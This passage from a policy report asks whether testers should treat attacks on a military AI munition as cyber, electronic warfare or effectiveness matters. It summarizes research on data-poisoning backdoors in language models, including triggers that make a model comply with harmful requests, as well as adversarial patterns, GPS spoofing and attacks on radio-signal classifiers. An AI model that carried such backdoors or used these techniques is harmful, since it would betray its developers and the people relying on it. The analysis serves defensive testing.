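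The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce nonsense. The researchers also trained two of the smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

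The researchers compared each model's writing with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. It worked on the largest model even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

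Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers took an existing model halfway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these were 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers adapt a trained model with a smaller dataset. The model learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and still refused them when it was absent. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

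The fine-tuning result is the most relevant to a weapon. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an enemy could infiltrate, although researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. The munition's program also gets its images from a contractor. Its managers could not safely assume that a large training set would dilute the effect of a few hundred poisoned images.

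The number 250 does not carry over to the munition, however, because the experiments used text, not images, and the backdoors were simple. The white triangle is still a realistic threat, since researchers first developed backdoor poisoning on images, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but the experiments don't show how many pictures it would take. The agent's original attack also differs because it has no trigger. He labels ordinary pictures of one type of tank as trucks. If the training set also contains 5,000 correctly labelled pictures of that tank, these contradict his 250, and the model will probably learn the right answer. If the white triangle appears only in his pictures, no other pictures in the training set contradict the label he gives it.

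The researchers also put the poison into the data themselves, so their results do not show how easily a spy could do it. A web page is open to anyone, whereas a contractor's image store may have locks, logs and few users. Poisoning through the web would matter if the contractor adapted a general image model that someone else had trained on public pictures. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do after pretraining. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The results are good evidence that programs should control who can add training data, but much weaker evidence of how likely such an attack is.

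### Weaknesses that have no patch

Cyber testing works best when someone can repair what the testers find. A vendor corrects the faulty code, the administrator installs the update, and the red team tries again. Many weaknesses in models can't be repaired this way. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study in which researchers got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, the doctored inputs used in evasion attacks, and another in which researchers defeated 13 proposed defences. One of the more durable defences is adversarial training, in which engineers add doctored pictures with correct labels to the training set, but it takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

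An invented example shows why this is awkward for a cyber team. The munition's model finds nine in ten uncovered tanks, but only four in ten covered with printed patterns. After adversarial training, it finds eight in ten uncovered tanks and seven in ten covered ones. If the enemy covers a share *p* of its tanks, the original model finds 9 − 5*p* in ten and the retrained model finds 8 − *p*, so the retrained model is better only if the enemy covers more than a quarter of its tanks. A red team can demonstrate the weakness, but choosing between the models requires a judgement about how the enemy will fight.

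Supporters of the cyber position can reply that security officials routinely deal with weaknesses they can't fix. When old weapons run on software that nobody can update, officials restrict how troops use them, add other protections, or accept the risk in writing. The CIO's procedure allows all of this. For instance, the program could have the crew confirm each target if the munition has a data link. This is a good reply on record-keeping, but it doesn't give the authorising official a way to decide how many missed tanks are acceptable, and he isn't responsible for the model's performance anyway.

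### Scans, databases and severity scores

An entry in a vulnerability database typically names a product and the affected versions, so one discovery helps everyone who uses that product. The weakness that a printed pattern exploits is spread across all of a model's weights. It may change when the contractor retrains the model, and perhaps no other weapon uses that model. Severity scores also fit poorly, because the usual scoring system depends partly on whether the attacker works over a network or has to handle the device, and enemy troops with a printed pattern do neither.

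Planted flaws raise a similar problem. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may not be able to audit a model's weights as they can often audit open-source software. They also cite a theoretical result describing backdoors that no one could detect by examining the model. If such backdoors prove practical, a cooperative team could inspect the munition's model file for months without finding one.

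Supporters reply that inspection was never the only tool. If nobody can find a backdoor in the finished model, controlling the people and data that produce it becomes more important, and that is cyber and supply chain work. They also reply that the adversarial assessment doesn't depend on severity scores. Under Gilmore's 2014 rules, testers already had to express the damage from a cyber attack in the measures they used to judge the weapon. For the munition, a red team could report that its attack cut the hit rate from nine in ten to four in ten, whether or not any database listed the flaw. This answers much of the objection about scores, but only for teams with someone who knows how to attack a model.

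### Attacks without a break-in

The decoy tank is the hardest case for this position. Enemy soldiers can set up an inflatable tank in a field without gaining access to any system, changing a file or stealing a password. If that is a cyber attack, so is almost any deception that works on a camera connected to a computer.

Some supporters could answer that an attack's result matters more than how the attacker achieves it. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system produce the attacker's preferred answer, and a munition that dives on a balloon has done that. The CIO's guide lists both evasion and physical access to the environment among the threats to AI systems in use. But the protections it recommends against the whole list are measures such as configuration control, encryption, scanning and monitoring. An encrypted, perfectly configured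 munition would still dive on the balloon. It would also fly past the printed pattern, and monitoring wouldn't reliably help, because detecting adversarial examples has proved as hard as defending against them.

A narrower answer is to leave out the decoy balloon. In an adversarial example, a person can usually still see what the object is, and only the model gets it wrong. The printed pattern fits that description, but the balloon doesn't, since it might also fool a soldier with binoculars. Cyber testers would then handle the pattern but not the balloon. However, the real-world evasion attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe include people who wore masks or wigs to fool face-recognition services. These are ordinary disguises, so the NIST taxonomy doesn't firmly separate evading a model from hiding from an observer. Whether a cyber attack requires a break-in is a separate dispute. If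 it does, the printed pattern doesn't belong to cyber testing either.

### The five attacks as cyber tests

Altering the model file is the attack best suited to cyber testing. The munition's makers can add a digital signature to each approved file, and the munition can reject any file without one. A cooperative team would try to load a modified model from the maintenance laptop, and a red team would try to gain access to the laptop. If either succeeds, the makers can fix the fault and the team can try again.

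The mislabelled images also belong in cyber testing, if the testing starts early. A team could ask permission to slip harmless marked pictures into the contractor's image store, see whether anyone notices, and follow them to the finished model. Developmental testers would do most of this work. Checking signatures would not be enough, because a signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If the agent is an authorised employee, he can sign his own false labels, so someone would also have to compare a sample of labels with the pictures.

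The argument for treating the false navigation signal as a cyber attack is that the receiver accepts data without properly checking who sent it, which is an authentication failure. That describes the flaw fairly, but electronic warfare specialists already have the equipment to test it. The inflatable tank would stay with the operational test agency unless supporters of the cyber view adopted the broadest definition of integrity.

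Testing the printed pattern would take two kinds of work. Cyber testers could find out whether an enemy can get a copy of the model, either from the contractor's network or from a munition that landed without exploding. Keeping the model secret would make the pattern harder to design but not impossible, because an enemy can train a substitute model, and patterns that fool one model often fool another. The team would still have to design a pattern, print it and find out how many covered tanks the munition misses, which would require several tanks, a test range and a supply of munitions.

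## The case for treating attacks on AI as electronic warfare

Electronic warfare specialists already run the kind of test required for the printed pattern. They put real equipment on a range, show its sensors something false and measure how often it fails. Their attacks don't require a break-in either. For decades they have jammed radios and made radars report aircraft that weren't there, while the equipment worked as its makers intended. The argument for treating attacks on AI as electronic warfare is that a model on the battlefield gets its information through a camera, a radar or a receiver, so an enemy can defeat it by controlling what that sensor receives.

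### Attack, protection and support

The main statement of US doctrine is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (Joint Publication 3-85, 2020), which replaced separate publications on electronic warfare and on managing radio frequencies. It renames electronic warfare "electromagnetic warfare" and splits it into three divisions.

Electromagnetic attack uses electromagnetic energy to degrade, neutralise or destroy an enemy's ability to fight. It includes jamming, inserting false signals into an enemy's transmissions, blinding optical sensors with lasers, and firing missiles that home in on a radar. Electromagnetic protection keeps friendly equipment working despite hostile or accidental interference. Examples include radios that switch frequencies and heat-seeking missiles with logic for ignoring flares. Electromagnetic support searches for transmissions so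 that a commander can identify and locate their sources.

The example munition resembles a heat-seeking missile that ignores flares. Flares are decoys, and engineers have long had to build seekers that can tell them from engines. A model that can tell an inflated tank from a steel one makes the same kind of distinction using visible light. Extraction resembles what the Joint Chiefs call "electromagnetic probing," which means sending radiation into an enemy's device to learn what it does and how well it does it. An attacker similarly queries a model to learn how it responds.

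Electronic warfare results already count in operational testing. The Department of Defense has operational test agencies consider electromagnetic protection, electromagnetic attack and deception when they judge whether an enemy can engage a system. If attacks on AI were assigned to electronic warfare specialists, the results would therefore still count toward the verdict on effectiveness.

### False targets and false positions

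A radar measures the distance to an aircraft by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. A jammer can record the pulse and send a copy back a microsecond after the true echo, which makes a false aircraft appear about 150 metres behind the real one. Simpler devices need no transmitter. Chaff is a cloud of thin metallic strips that fills the radar's view with echoes, and a corner reflector sends so much of the radar's energy straight back that a small object can look like a large one.

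The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe deception as presenting "enemy operators and higher-level processing functions with erroneous inputs", through either sensors or communications networks. An image-recognition model is a processing function and the printed pattern is an erroneous input, although the Joint Chiefs were probably not thinking of such models.

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the differences between the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out or replace them. To replace them, a spoofer transmits slightly stronger imitations and then gradually shifts their timing. A radio wave travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a tiny timing error is enough to put the example munition over the wrong field.

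An enemy who can't forge navigation signals can receive real ones and rebroadcast them on the same frequency, which is called meaconing. A receiver that locks on to rebroadcast satellite signals calculates roughly the position of the antenna that picked them up, instead of its own. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because the rebroadcast signal is genuine.

*Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions* (Olson, Catudal and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, divides a transmission into four layers that are useful for comparing such attacks: power, waveform, protocol (the communication rules) and message. A noise jammer relies mainly on power. The navigation spoofer needs a strong enough signal with the right waveform, in a format that the receiver accepts, carrying a false message. The study counts attacks through protocols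 and messages as electromagnetic attacks, so fooling a receiver is as much electronic warfare as overpowering it. It also concludes that electromagnetic attack and cyber operations cannot be cleanly separated, which weakens any claim that electronic warfare specialists alone should handle such attacks.

### Reprogramming and retraining

Much electronic warfare equipment relies on stored descriptions of enemy signals. A warning receiver compares what it hears with a library and tells the pilot which radar is watching. When the enemy changes the radar, the library goes out of date, and the services have a standing procedure for updating it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out four phases:

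1. Collectors record enemy signals, and analysts identify what has changed. They then check whether the change is a new capability, a malfunction or an error in the collection.
2. Analysts work out how the change affects American equipment, and the service that uses the equipment decides on a response.
3. Specialists develop the response and check it with simulations, bench tests or range tests. They usually consider a change in tactics first, because new software or hardware takes longer.
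4. Units brief the new tactics or install the new software or hardware.

The electronic warfare approach suits a weakness that nobody can fix permanently. Cyber testers expect a fix to close a vulnerability, whereas electronic warfare specialists expect the enemy to change its signals again. For the example munition, intelligence staff would photograph the new patterns, testers would measure how many tanks covered in them the munition misses, and crews would attack from another angle or use another weapon while engineers retrained the model.

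The speed of this cycle matters because an enemy can print a new sheet in an afternoon. Colonel Joshua Koslov told reporters that the Air Force had updated its F-15s and B-52s every quarter, according to Breaking Defense (2023). His goal was to do this in three hours. A frontline unit would send its data to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, where people and algorithms would work out how to retune the equipment. The wing would then produce files in the formats that different systems need. In December 2024 the wing's commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, was still looking for tools to automate parts of the work, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, think some threats will require the software to process intelligence within seconds or minutes, according to ExecutiveGov.

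Retraining a model is harder in two ways, the first of which is collecting data on the attack. A radar has to transmit to be useful, so distant receivers can record it. A printed sheet transmits nothing, and the munition with the best view of it is destroyed when it detonates. Unless the munition transmits its pictures before impact, the analysts may know only that it missed. They would then struggle with the checking step, because an ordinary miss and a successful attack look alike from a distance.

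The other difficulty is that retraining a model may make it worse on an old pattern, whereas adding a radar to a library leaves most of the other entries unchanged. If a program tracks ten types of vehicle and twenty known patterns, testers have to recheck 200 combinations, as well as the uncovered vehicles. A three-hour update is plausible for a data file, but for a model it would require a large automated test set and probably fewer range tests than testers would want.

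Researchers are working on models that adapt faster. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) combines meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new cases quickly, with methods for adjusting to changed conditions, and applies both to models that classify radio signals. If this work succeeds, retraining would come closer to the speed of reprogramming, though engineers would still have to check how each adaptation affected the rest of the model.

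Electronic warfare also uses wartime reserve modes, settings that a service keeps secret until war so that the enemy can't prepare for them. A program could likewise hold back a second model for the munition. The protection would be partial, since a pattern made for the first model might also fool the second.

### Fooling models that classify radio signals

The best-documented link between electronic warfare and attacks on AI involves modulation, the way a radio wave carries data through changes in its strength, phase or frequency. Identifying a signal's modulation helps a listener work out what kind of transmitter sent it. Engineers have trained neural networks to identify modulation, and researchers have attacked those networks.

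Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, used a public set of 220,000 simulated signals covering 11 types of modulation at 20 levels of noise. Each signal was a list of 256 numbers. A network trained on half of them learned to identify the modulation. The attacker transmits a weak extra signal *r*, so that the receiver gets *x* + *r* instead of the original *x*. The goal is to find the weakest *r* that changes the network's answer. For each possible wrong answer, they calculated which direction of change pushed the network towards it, then searched by repeated halving for the smallest step that worked. They kept the weakest of the resulting signals.

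They measured the strength of the extra signal against both the noise and the original signal. In decibels, where every 10 means a factor of ten, the two measures are linked by

perturbation-to-noise ratio = perturbation-to-signal ratio + signal-to-noise ratio.

If the original signal is ten times as strong as the noise (10 dB) and the extra signal is a tenth as strong as the original (−10 dB), the extra signal is as strong as the noise (0 dB). An extra signal of about that strength could make the network misclassify every signal at all three noise levels the researchers plotted.

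That attacker knew the network, knew the exact signal in advance and had perfect timing. Sadeghi and Larsson then dropped these advantages. They took a sample of signals, found the most damaging direction for each, and used principal component analysis to extract the direction the sample had in common. This gave them one fixed extra signal to use against any transmission. At a tenth of the original signal's power, it cut the network's accuracy by half, while random noise of the same power did far less damage. Computing it took 0.3 seconds on one graphics card, against 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier method. An extra signal designed on a substitute network of a different type worked about as well, even when it was shifted randomly in time.

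The comparison with jamming is weak evidence because the jammer in the experiment sent only random noise. A skilled operator who imitates the enemy's own signals might do much better. The researchers also added *r* to *x* in software instead of transmitting it. A real radio wave arrives weakened, delayed and mixed with its own echoes, which can spoil a carefully shaped signal. Researchers soon took up this problem in papers such as *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (2019), on the physical robustness of such attacks, and *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020). To test a weapon, testers would have to transmit over realistic distances, preferably to a moving receiver.

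Recent work has widened the range of attacks. *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on neural networks that recognise 11 types of modulation. To guide the attack, the researchers used a technique that estimates which parts of an input most affect a model's answer. The attack's success rate rose as reception improved, reaching about 80% against one type of network when the signal was some 40 times as strong as the noise. Success rates were somewhat higher against two other types of network. When the signal was weak, the method outperformed two earlier backdoor attacks.

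The same mathematics can also protect a transmission. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) considers a sender who alters his own signal so that an eavesdropper's network misidentifies the modulation. In the Joint Chiefs' terms, this looks more like protection than attack. The researchers trained the network on a public radio dataset and scored each method by how often it fooled the network. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) tests a defence for the classifier on six kinds of signal.

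None of these networks identifies tanks, so the success rates are not evidence about the example munition. The skill does carry over, because engineers use the same calculation to find the most damaging extra signal and to design a printed pattern. Electronic warfare units are also adopting AI in their own equipment, so they will need people who can attack a model whatever happens to the munition. Their practice of measuring a jammer's strength relative to the signal's would also work for radio attacks, but not for a printed sheet, which has no transmitter power.

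### A sheet that transmits nothing

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide electromagnetic attack into active and passive forms, with chaff and corner reflectors as passive examples, and their description of jamming includes reflecting energy as well as radiating it. This partly answers the objection that a printed sheet, like an inflatable tank, has no antenna or power supply, because the sheet works by reflecting sunlight into a camera.

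The Joint Chiefs also count visible light as part of the electromagnetic spectrum, along with radio waves, microwaves and infrared. Their list of countermeasures against optical and infrared sensors includes smoke, decoys and materials that suppress a vehicle's signature, and they specifically mention that such countermeasures impair precision-guided weapons. The example munition is a precision-guided weapon with a camera, so an electronic warfare officer could claim both the sheet and the balloon as electronic warfare with only a slightly loose reading of the text.

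Doctrine does not treat everything a camera sees as electronic warfare. Both of its examples of passive attack concern radar. The Joint Chiefs class reducing a vehicle's visible signature as protection, so a sheet that hides a tank could belong to a different division from one that misleads a weapon. A better guide is their distinction between protection, which guards against interference, and defensive electromagnetic attack, which stops an enemy from using the spectrum to guide a weapon. By that test, the printed pattern is a defensive attack. So is an ordinary camouflage net if the enemy aims with cameras, and electronic warfare would then include much of what soldiers have always done to avoid being shot.

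There is a practical reason to stop short of that. Commanders coordinate jammers closely because badly planned jamming can cut off their own radios, but a printed sheet doesn't interfere with radios or need a frequency. The Joint Chiefs also wrote their publication to help commanders plan operations, so it can show that the sheet resembles known countermeasures, but it doesn't assign test teams.

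### Poisoning without a signal

Data poisoning fits electronic warfare less well, because the mislabelled images never pass through the munition's sensors. Electronic warfare testers would notice the effect only if they tested the finished munition against the affected kind of tank, which they would have no particular reason to choose.

Electronic warfare testers can do a little more about a backdoor, because its trigger has to arrive through a sensor. If the trigger is a white triangle painted on enemy turrets, the munition's camera picks it up as it would any other countermeasure. A test team could keep a collection of likely triggers and try each one, but it would still be guessing which trigger the attacker chose.

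An enemy can poison a model by radio if the model learns from intercepted signals. An enemy who knows that American aircraft record his radars could transmit misleading signals in peacetime, hoping that they end up in the training data. The analysts who validate new signals before reprogramming would be the right people to catch him. But the munition's model learns from labelled photographs, so their checks wouldn't help against the agent in the contractor's office.

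Olson and colleagues point to a difference that explains why poisoning fits poorly under electronic warfare. Power or line of sight usually confines an electromagnetic attack to one area, while the limits on a cyber attack are often logical, such as which systems connect to which. They were writing about the risks American commanders take when they attack, but the distinction also applies to enemy attacks. A printed sheet protects the tank beneath it, while bad training labels affect every munition that carries the model, wherever it flies.

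### The five attacks as electronic warfare

The false navigation signal is the clearest case. Testers can vary the transmitter's power and distance and record when the munition leaves its course. They need permission because interference with GPS can affect civilians, and in 2020 the Joint Chiefs of Staff made US Strategic Command responsible for approving much of this interference for tests. The Joint Navigation Warfare Center in New Mexico specialises in these threats and can run independent field tests. However, a navigation specialist may end the test after finding that the munition was two kilometres off course, when the commander also needs to know whether the model then mistook a tractor for a tank.

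Electronic warfare testers could run the inflatable tank as a countermeasure test, though an operational test agency can set one up without their help. They would have little role in testing the altered model file. An enemy might send the file over a radio link if the munition had one, and the Joint Chiefs do foresee electromagnetic attacks that deliver malicious code, but in the example the file reaches the munition by cable from a maintenance laptop. Whoever guards the contractor's files should handle the mislabelled images.

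Electronic warfare methods would help most in testing the printed pattern. A team could test the pattern as it tests a jammer, at different distances, angles and light levels, to find out where the munition stops recognising the tank. It could add each new pattern to a library and try the whole library on every retrained model. The team would still need someone who can compute the patterns. It would also need a real crew to fly the munition, because a table of angles and distances doesn't show whether the crew would notice the misses.

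## The case for treating attacks on AI as part of effectiveness testing

People who want attacks on AI to count under effectiveness start from the legal definition of operational testing. Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, as published on govinfo, defines operational test and evaluation as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" that determines whether a weapon is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". Tank crews hide from anyone trying to kill them, so a test against tanks parked in the open isn't realistic. If the example munition flies past tanks under printed sheets, the unit that depends on it can't stop the tanks. On this view the munition is ineffective, whether an engineer computed the pattern on the sheet or the crew smeared the tank with mud.

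The verdict matters because a major weapon can't go beyond low-rate production until it completes its initial operational test. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a summary of the law, the Director must then report to the congressional defence committees on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

The same reasoning would put every kind of attack under effectiveness testing, however, because an intruder on the maintenance laptop and a jammer are also realistic combat conditions. Supporters can accept that, since specialists would still break into laptops and transmit false signals, and the test agency would measure the results in tanks hit. Gilmore asked cyber teams for much the same thing in 2014, so the disagreement with the cyber position is mostly about who plans the test and which attacks it has to include.

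The Pentagon's rules for test plans partly support both sides. DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) directs programs to measure effectiveness in a "contested, congested, and constrained environment" with operational users, but it puts threats to a weapon's AI components under survivability. A printed sheet does the munition no harm, so supporters can point instead to the rules on lethality, which already cover enemy countermeasures.

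### Flares

A simple heat-seeking missile steers towards the hottest thing it detects, so it will follow a flare that burns hotter than the aircraft's engines. Flares also support the electronic warfare position, but advocates of the effectiveness position point to how testers have scored them.

By the early 1970s, American testers were measuring how well flares worked against missiles. Toothman and Loughmiller (1971), in *F-4B and F-8 Flare Effectiveness Against the ATOLL Missile (AA-2)*, studied flares against a Soviet missile for the Naval Research Laboratory. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD, 1974) reported on airborne trials at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that tested a standard American flare against both the ATOLL and the American Falcon missile. The flares were meant to protect aircraft, but a flare that draws off a Falcon also exposes a weakness in the missile,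 so the same trial produces evidence about both the countermeasure and the weapon.

The closest precedent for the example munition is the AIM-9X Sidewinder, a short-range missile whose seeker forms an infrared picture. According to *AIM-9X Sidewinder Air-to-Air Missile*, its requirements included a probability of killing a target that used countermeasures in front of a cluttered background. The Pentagon's rules on attacks on AI have no pass mark of this kind.

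In the AIM-9X missile's first operational test, the Air Force and Navy flew 22 missions, seven of them with live warheads, against a drone that stood in for an enemy aircraft. The missile did better against countermeasures than older missiles, "but not as much as intended", according to DOT&E's *AIM-9X Air-to-Air Missile*, from 2004. DOT&E still rated it effective. Trials of improved seeker software then found problems serious enough to delay the next operational test.

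The services tested a software upgrade for the AIM-9X missile from May to October 2007. They flew 105 captive-carry flights, in which an aircraft carries the missile with its seeker running but doesn't launch it, and they fired three missiles at drones. One missile killed its target, one was fired from too far away, and one failed to track, according to DOT&E's *AIM-9X Air-to-Air Missile Upgrade*. The upgrade was supposed to fix a weakness against flares, according to another DOT&E report. DOT&E couldn't readily see an improvement by comparing results from separate tests, so it recommended testing the old and new versions side by side.

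A revised version of the missile finished its operational test in October 2008, DOT&E reported. By 2015 the services had tested new hardware with 19 scored launches, 26 captive-carry missions and 20,000 simulation runs. Fifteen of the launches were lethal, and DOT&E again rated the missile effective, according to its *AIM-9X*. DOT&E noted that engineers later wrote new algorithms to improve the missile's performance against infrared countermeasures such as flares.

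Specialists took part throughout this period but did not decide the verdict. The Pentagon's Center for Countermeasures measures how precision-guided weapons perform when an enemy uses countermeasures, and DOT&E says that this work supports evaluations of effectiveness and suitability. An equivalent group could design patterns that fool AI models and give those patterns to the operational test agency. This precedent is good evidence that attacks on AI can be treated as part of effectiveness testing.

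The record also contains warnings. In 2004 a missile with a known shortfall against countermeasures received the same one-word rating as a missile without that shortfall, so a general who read only the rating would have learned nothing about flares. In 2015 the office called the new version effective while the Air Force and Navy were still planning its cyber tests. If officials had classed flares as a cyber matter, they could have called the missile effective before they had any evidence about flares.

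Test results can also depend on whose flares the testers use. The AIM-9P, an older Sidewinder, reportedly ignored American flares and went after Soviet ones. When an AIM-9X failed to hit a Syrian Su-22 in June 2017, some commentators suspected a similar problem, though the public evidence doesn't establish the cause. Similarly, a pattern that an American laboratory makes to test the munition may not resemble an enemy's.

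### Decoys in space

The dispute over missile defence has lasted longer and produced less agreement. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system tries to destroy long-range missiles by hitting their warheads in space. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. The interceptor has to pick out the warhead by appearance and motion.

In an October 1999 test, an interceptor hit a mock warhead accompanied by one large balloon. Critics objected that the balloon looked very different from the warhead and that the interceptor had advance information about what it would see. In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the security studies program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a technical study of the planned missile defence. *Countermeasures* argued that any country able to build a long-range missile could also defeat the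 defence with simple measures. For example, it could hide the warhead inside a balloon and release it among many empty ones, so it would not need decoys that looked like a warhead. The equivalent on the ground would be to put the same sheet over every tank and truck.

Philip Coyle, then the Director, also urged the program to test against a wider range of simple countermeasures. Defenders of the program replied that early tests had to show whether one object could hit another in space at all, and that harder targets could follow. This was a reasonable answer for a development test, but a weaker one when the question was whether the system would work in a war.

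Officials have since specified the kind of enemy countermeasures their conclusions cover. After an intercept test in May 2017, a Pentagon memo credited the system with protecting the country from multiple missiles using "basic countermeasures", ExecutiveGov reported. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* now states that the system can defend against "a small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures". This kind of conclusion is more useful than the single word used for the Sidewinder, because a commander can see that nobody has promised success against difficult decoys.

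However, the Director's office reports that enemies develop missiles faster than American testers develop targets and models to represent them. The office rejected one version of the test plan in December 2024 because the program lacked resources for future flight tests. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*, reported the office's concern that the Missile Defense Agency was struggling to keep up with new countermeasures and electronic warfare tactics. The office thinks the agency should look into targets with features that testers can adjust, so they can explore many variations methodically.

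This precedent supports the effectiveness position in principle but counts against it in practice. Almost everyone agrees that decoys affect whether missile defence works, but that agreement hasn't led to enough realistic decoys for testing. Missile defence is unusual because since 2002 it has had special permission to field equipment as soon as the technology allows. Still, the managers of an ordinary munition could also postpone testing against hard targets and call the tests they do run operational.

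### Enemy behaviour as a test factor

Adjustable targets suit a method called design of experiments. Planners list the conditions likely to affect the result, called factors, and choose a few settings for each, called levels. They then spread the trials over combinations of levels so that they can separate each factor's effect. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still recommends the method as a way to get the most information from limited resources.

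For the example munition, one factor would be what the enemy does to hide a tank, and another would be the light. Suppose testers make ten attacks under each of six combinations and count the tanks destroyed. These results are invented:

| Countermeasure | Midday | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 |
| Ordinary camouflage net | 6 | 5 |
| Printed pattern | 4 | 7 |

The net saves three tanks in ten at either time of day. The pattern saves five in ten at midday but only one in ten at dusk, when the camera sees less colour. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. A team that tested the pattern only at dusk would have judged it nearly harmless.

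Testers can then turn the hit rates into results for the mission. A platoon with 20 munitions could expect to destroy 18 uncovered tanks at midday, but only eight covered with patterned sheets. If its job is to stop a company of 14, it would succeed against the uncovered tanks and fail against the covered ones. The testers don't need to know anything about the model to work this out. To find out whether the engineer's calculation matters, they could also test a sheet of the same size in ordinary colours and compare the results with those for the computed pattern.

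Three countermeasures, two light conditions, three angles of approach and four types of vehicle make 72 combinations, and ten attacks on each would take 720 munitions. Planners usually test a carefully chosen fraction and estimate the rest, which works well if the factors combine in simple ways. If a pattern fails abruptly at one angle or distance, these tests could miss the failure.

The test also needs targets, and the Director's office wants ranges to have enough movable replicas of enemy air defence vehicles, with the coatings, camouflage and decoys that enemy operators typically use. A tester could cover a replica with a printed sheet as easily as with a camouflage net, so this part of the test would need little new equipment.

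### Attackers who can change more than a few pixels

Much early research on evasion assumed that an attacker could change a given picture only by an amount too small for a person to notice. Justin Gilmer, a machine learning researcher at Google, and his colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that this assumption described few real attackers. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

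Gilmer and his colleagues sorted attackers by what each has to preserve. Some need an image that people can't tell apart from the original. Others must keep its content but can change how it looks, and some can submit anything they like. The researchers wanted anyone proposing a defence to first say who the attacker was and what the attacker could do.

The tank crew under the printed sheet needs a tank that can still drive and shoot, but the sheet can look garish. The crew that inflates a decoy doesn't need a tank at all. Even if engineers hardened the munition's model against invisible changes, both crews could still defeat it. Supporters of the effectiveness position conclude that planners should start with what enemy soldiers can do in the field, including cheap and obvious tactics.

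Other researchers defended tests with small changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, gives reasons to study attacks even without a particular criminal or enemy in mind, such as learning how a model behaves in the worst case. Small changes are also easy to define, so laboratories can compare results. An attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones, so failing the narrow test is still a reason for concern.

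That last argument is weaker outdoors. A soldier can change far more of the picture than the attacker in the laboratory, but he has much less control over each pixel. A faint change that fools the model on a computer may be lost to printing, sunlight and camera movement. The laboratory test can therefore give false alarms about performance in the field as well as miss real problems.

Tom Brown and others (2018) offered a different answer in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They proposed a contest in which the attacker could submit any picture that people agreed was clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle, and a defence lost if it made a single confident mistake. This removes the artificial limit on the size of the change, although telling birds from bicycles is very different from finding a tank in a wood. Evidence from crime supports Gilmer's view. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, in *"Real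 Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found mostly simple tricks. Armies have more money and engineers than most phishing gangs, so an enemy may use both simple tricks and gradient-based attacks.

### How much a few shots can show

Critics of the effectiveness position point out that every launch destroys a munition. The AIM-9X program planned up to 22 developmental and 22 operational launches of guided missiles. AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile, had 103 developmental and 69 operational launches.

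Suppose the test agency has 21 of the example munitions and fires seven at uncovered tanks, seven at tanks under nets and seven at tanks under patterns. Six hit the uncovered tanks and three hit the patterned ones. If the pattern had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about 13% of the time, so a contractor could fairly say that the test hadn't proved anything.

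Captive-carry flights are the best way to get a larger sample, since an aircraft can carry one munition past the tanks many times. If the model finds a tank in four of ten looks, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. With 40 in 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. But a hundred looks at one tank on one afternoon are not independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger. The flights also leave out the final dive, when the tank fills more of the picture and the model may recognise it.

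Simulation can fill some of the gaps. DOT&E reported that AIM-9X testers used simulations to cover many threats, backgrounds and countermeasures, and used live firings to check the simulations. The simulations therefore depend on good live tests. DOT&E's *AIM-9X Block II Sidewinder*, from its report on fiscal year 2024, said that a planned test had too few live missiles to assess two new capabilities, and that the lack of stand-ins for many modern threats made the simulations harder to validate. A simulated pattern would be even harder to trust than a simulated net, because small errors in colour or glare could change whether the pattern works.

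### What the testers know about the model

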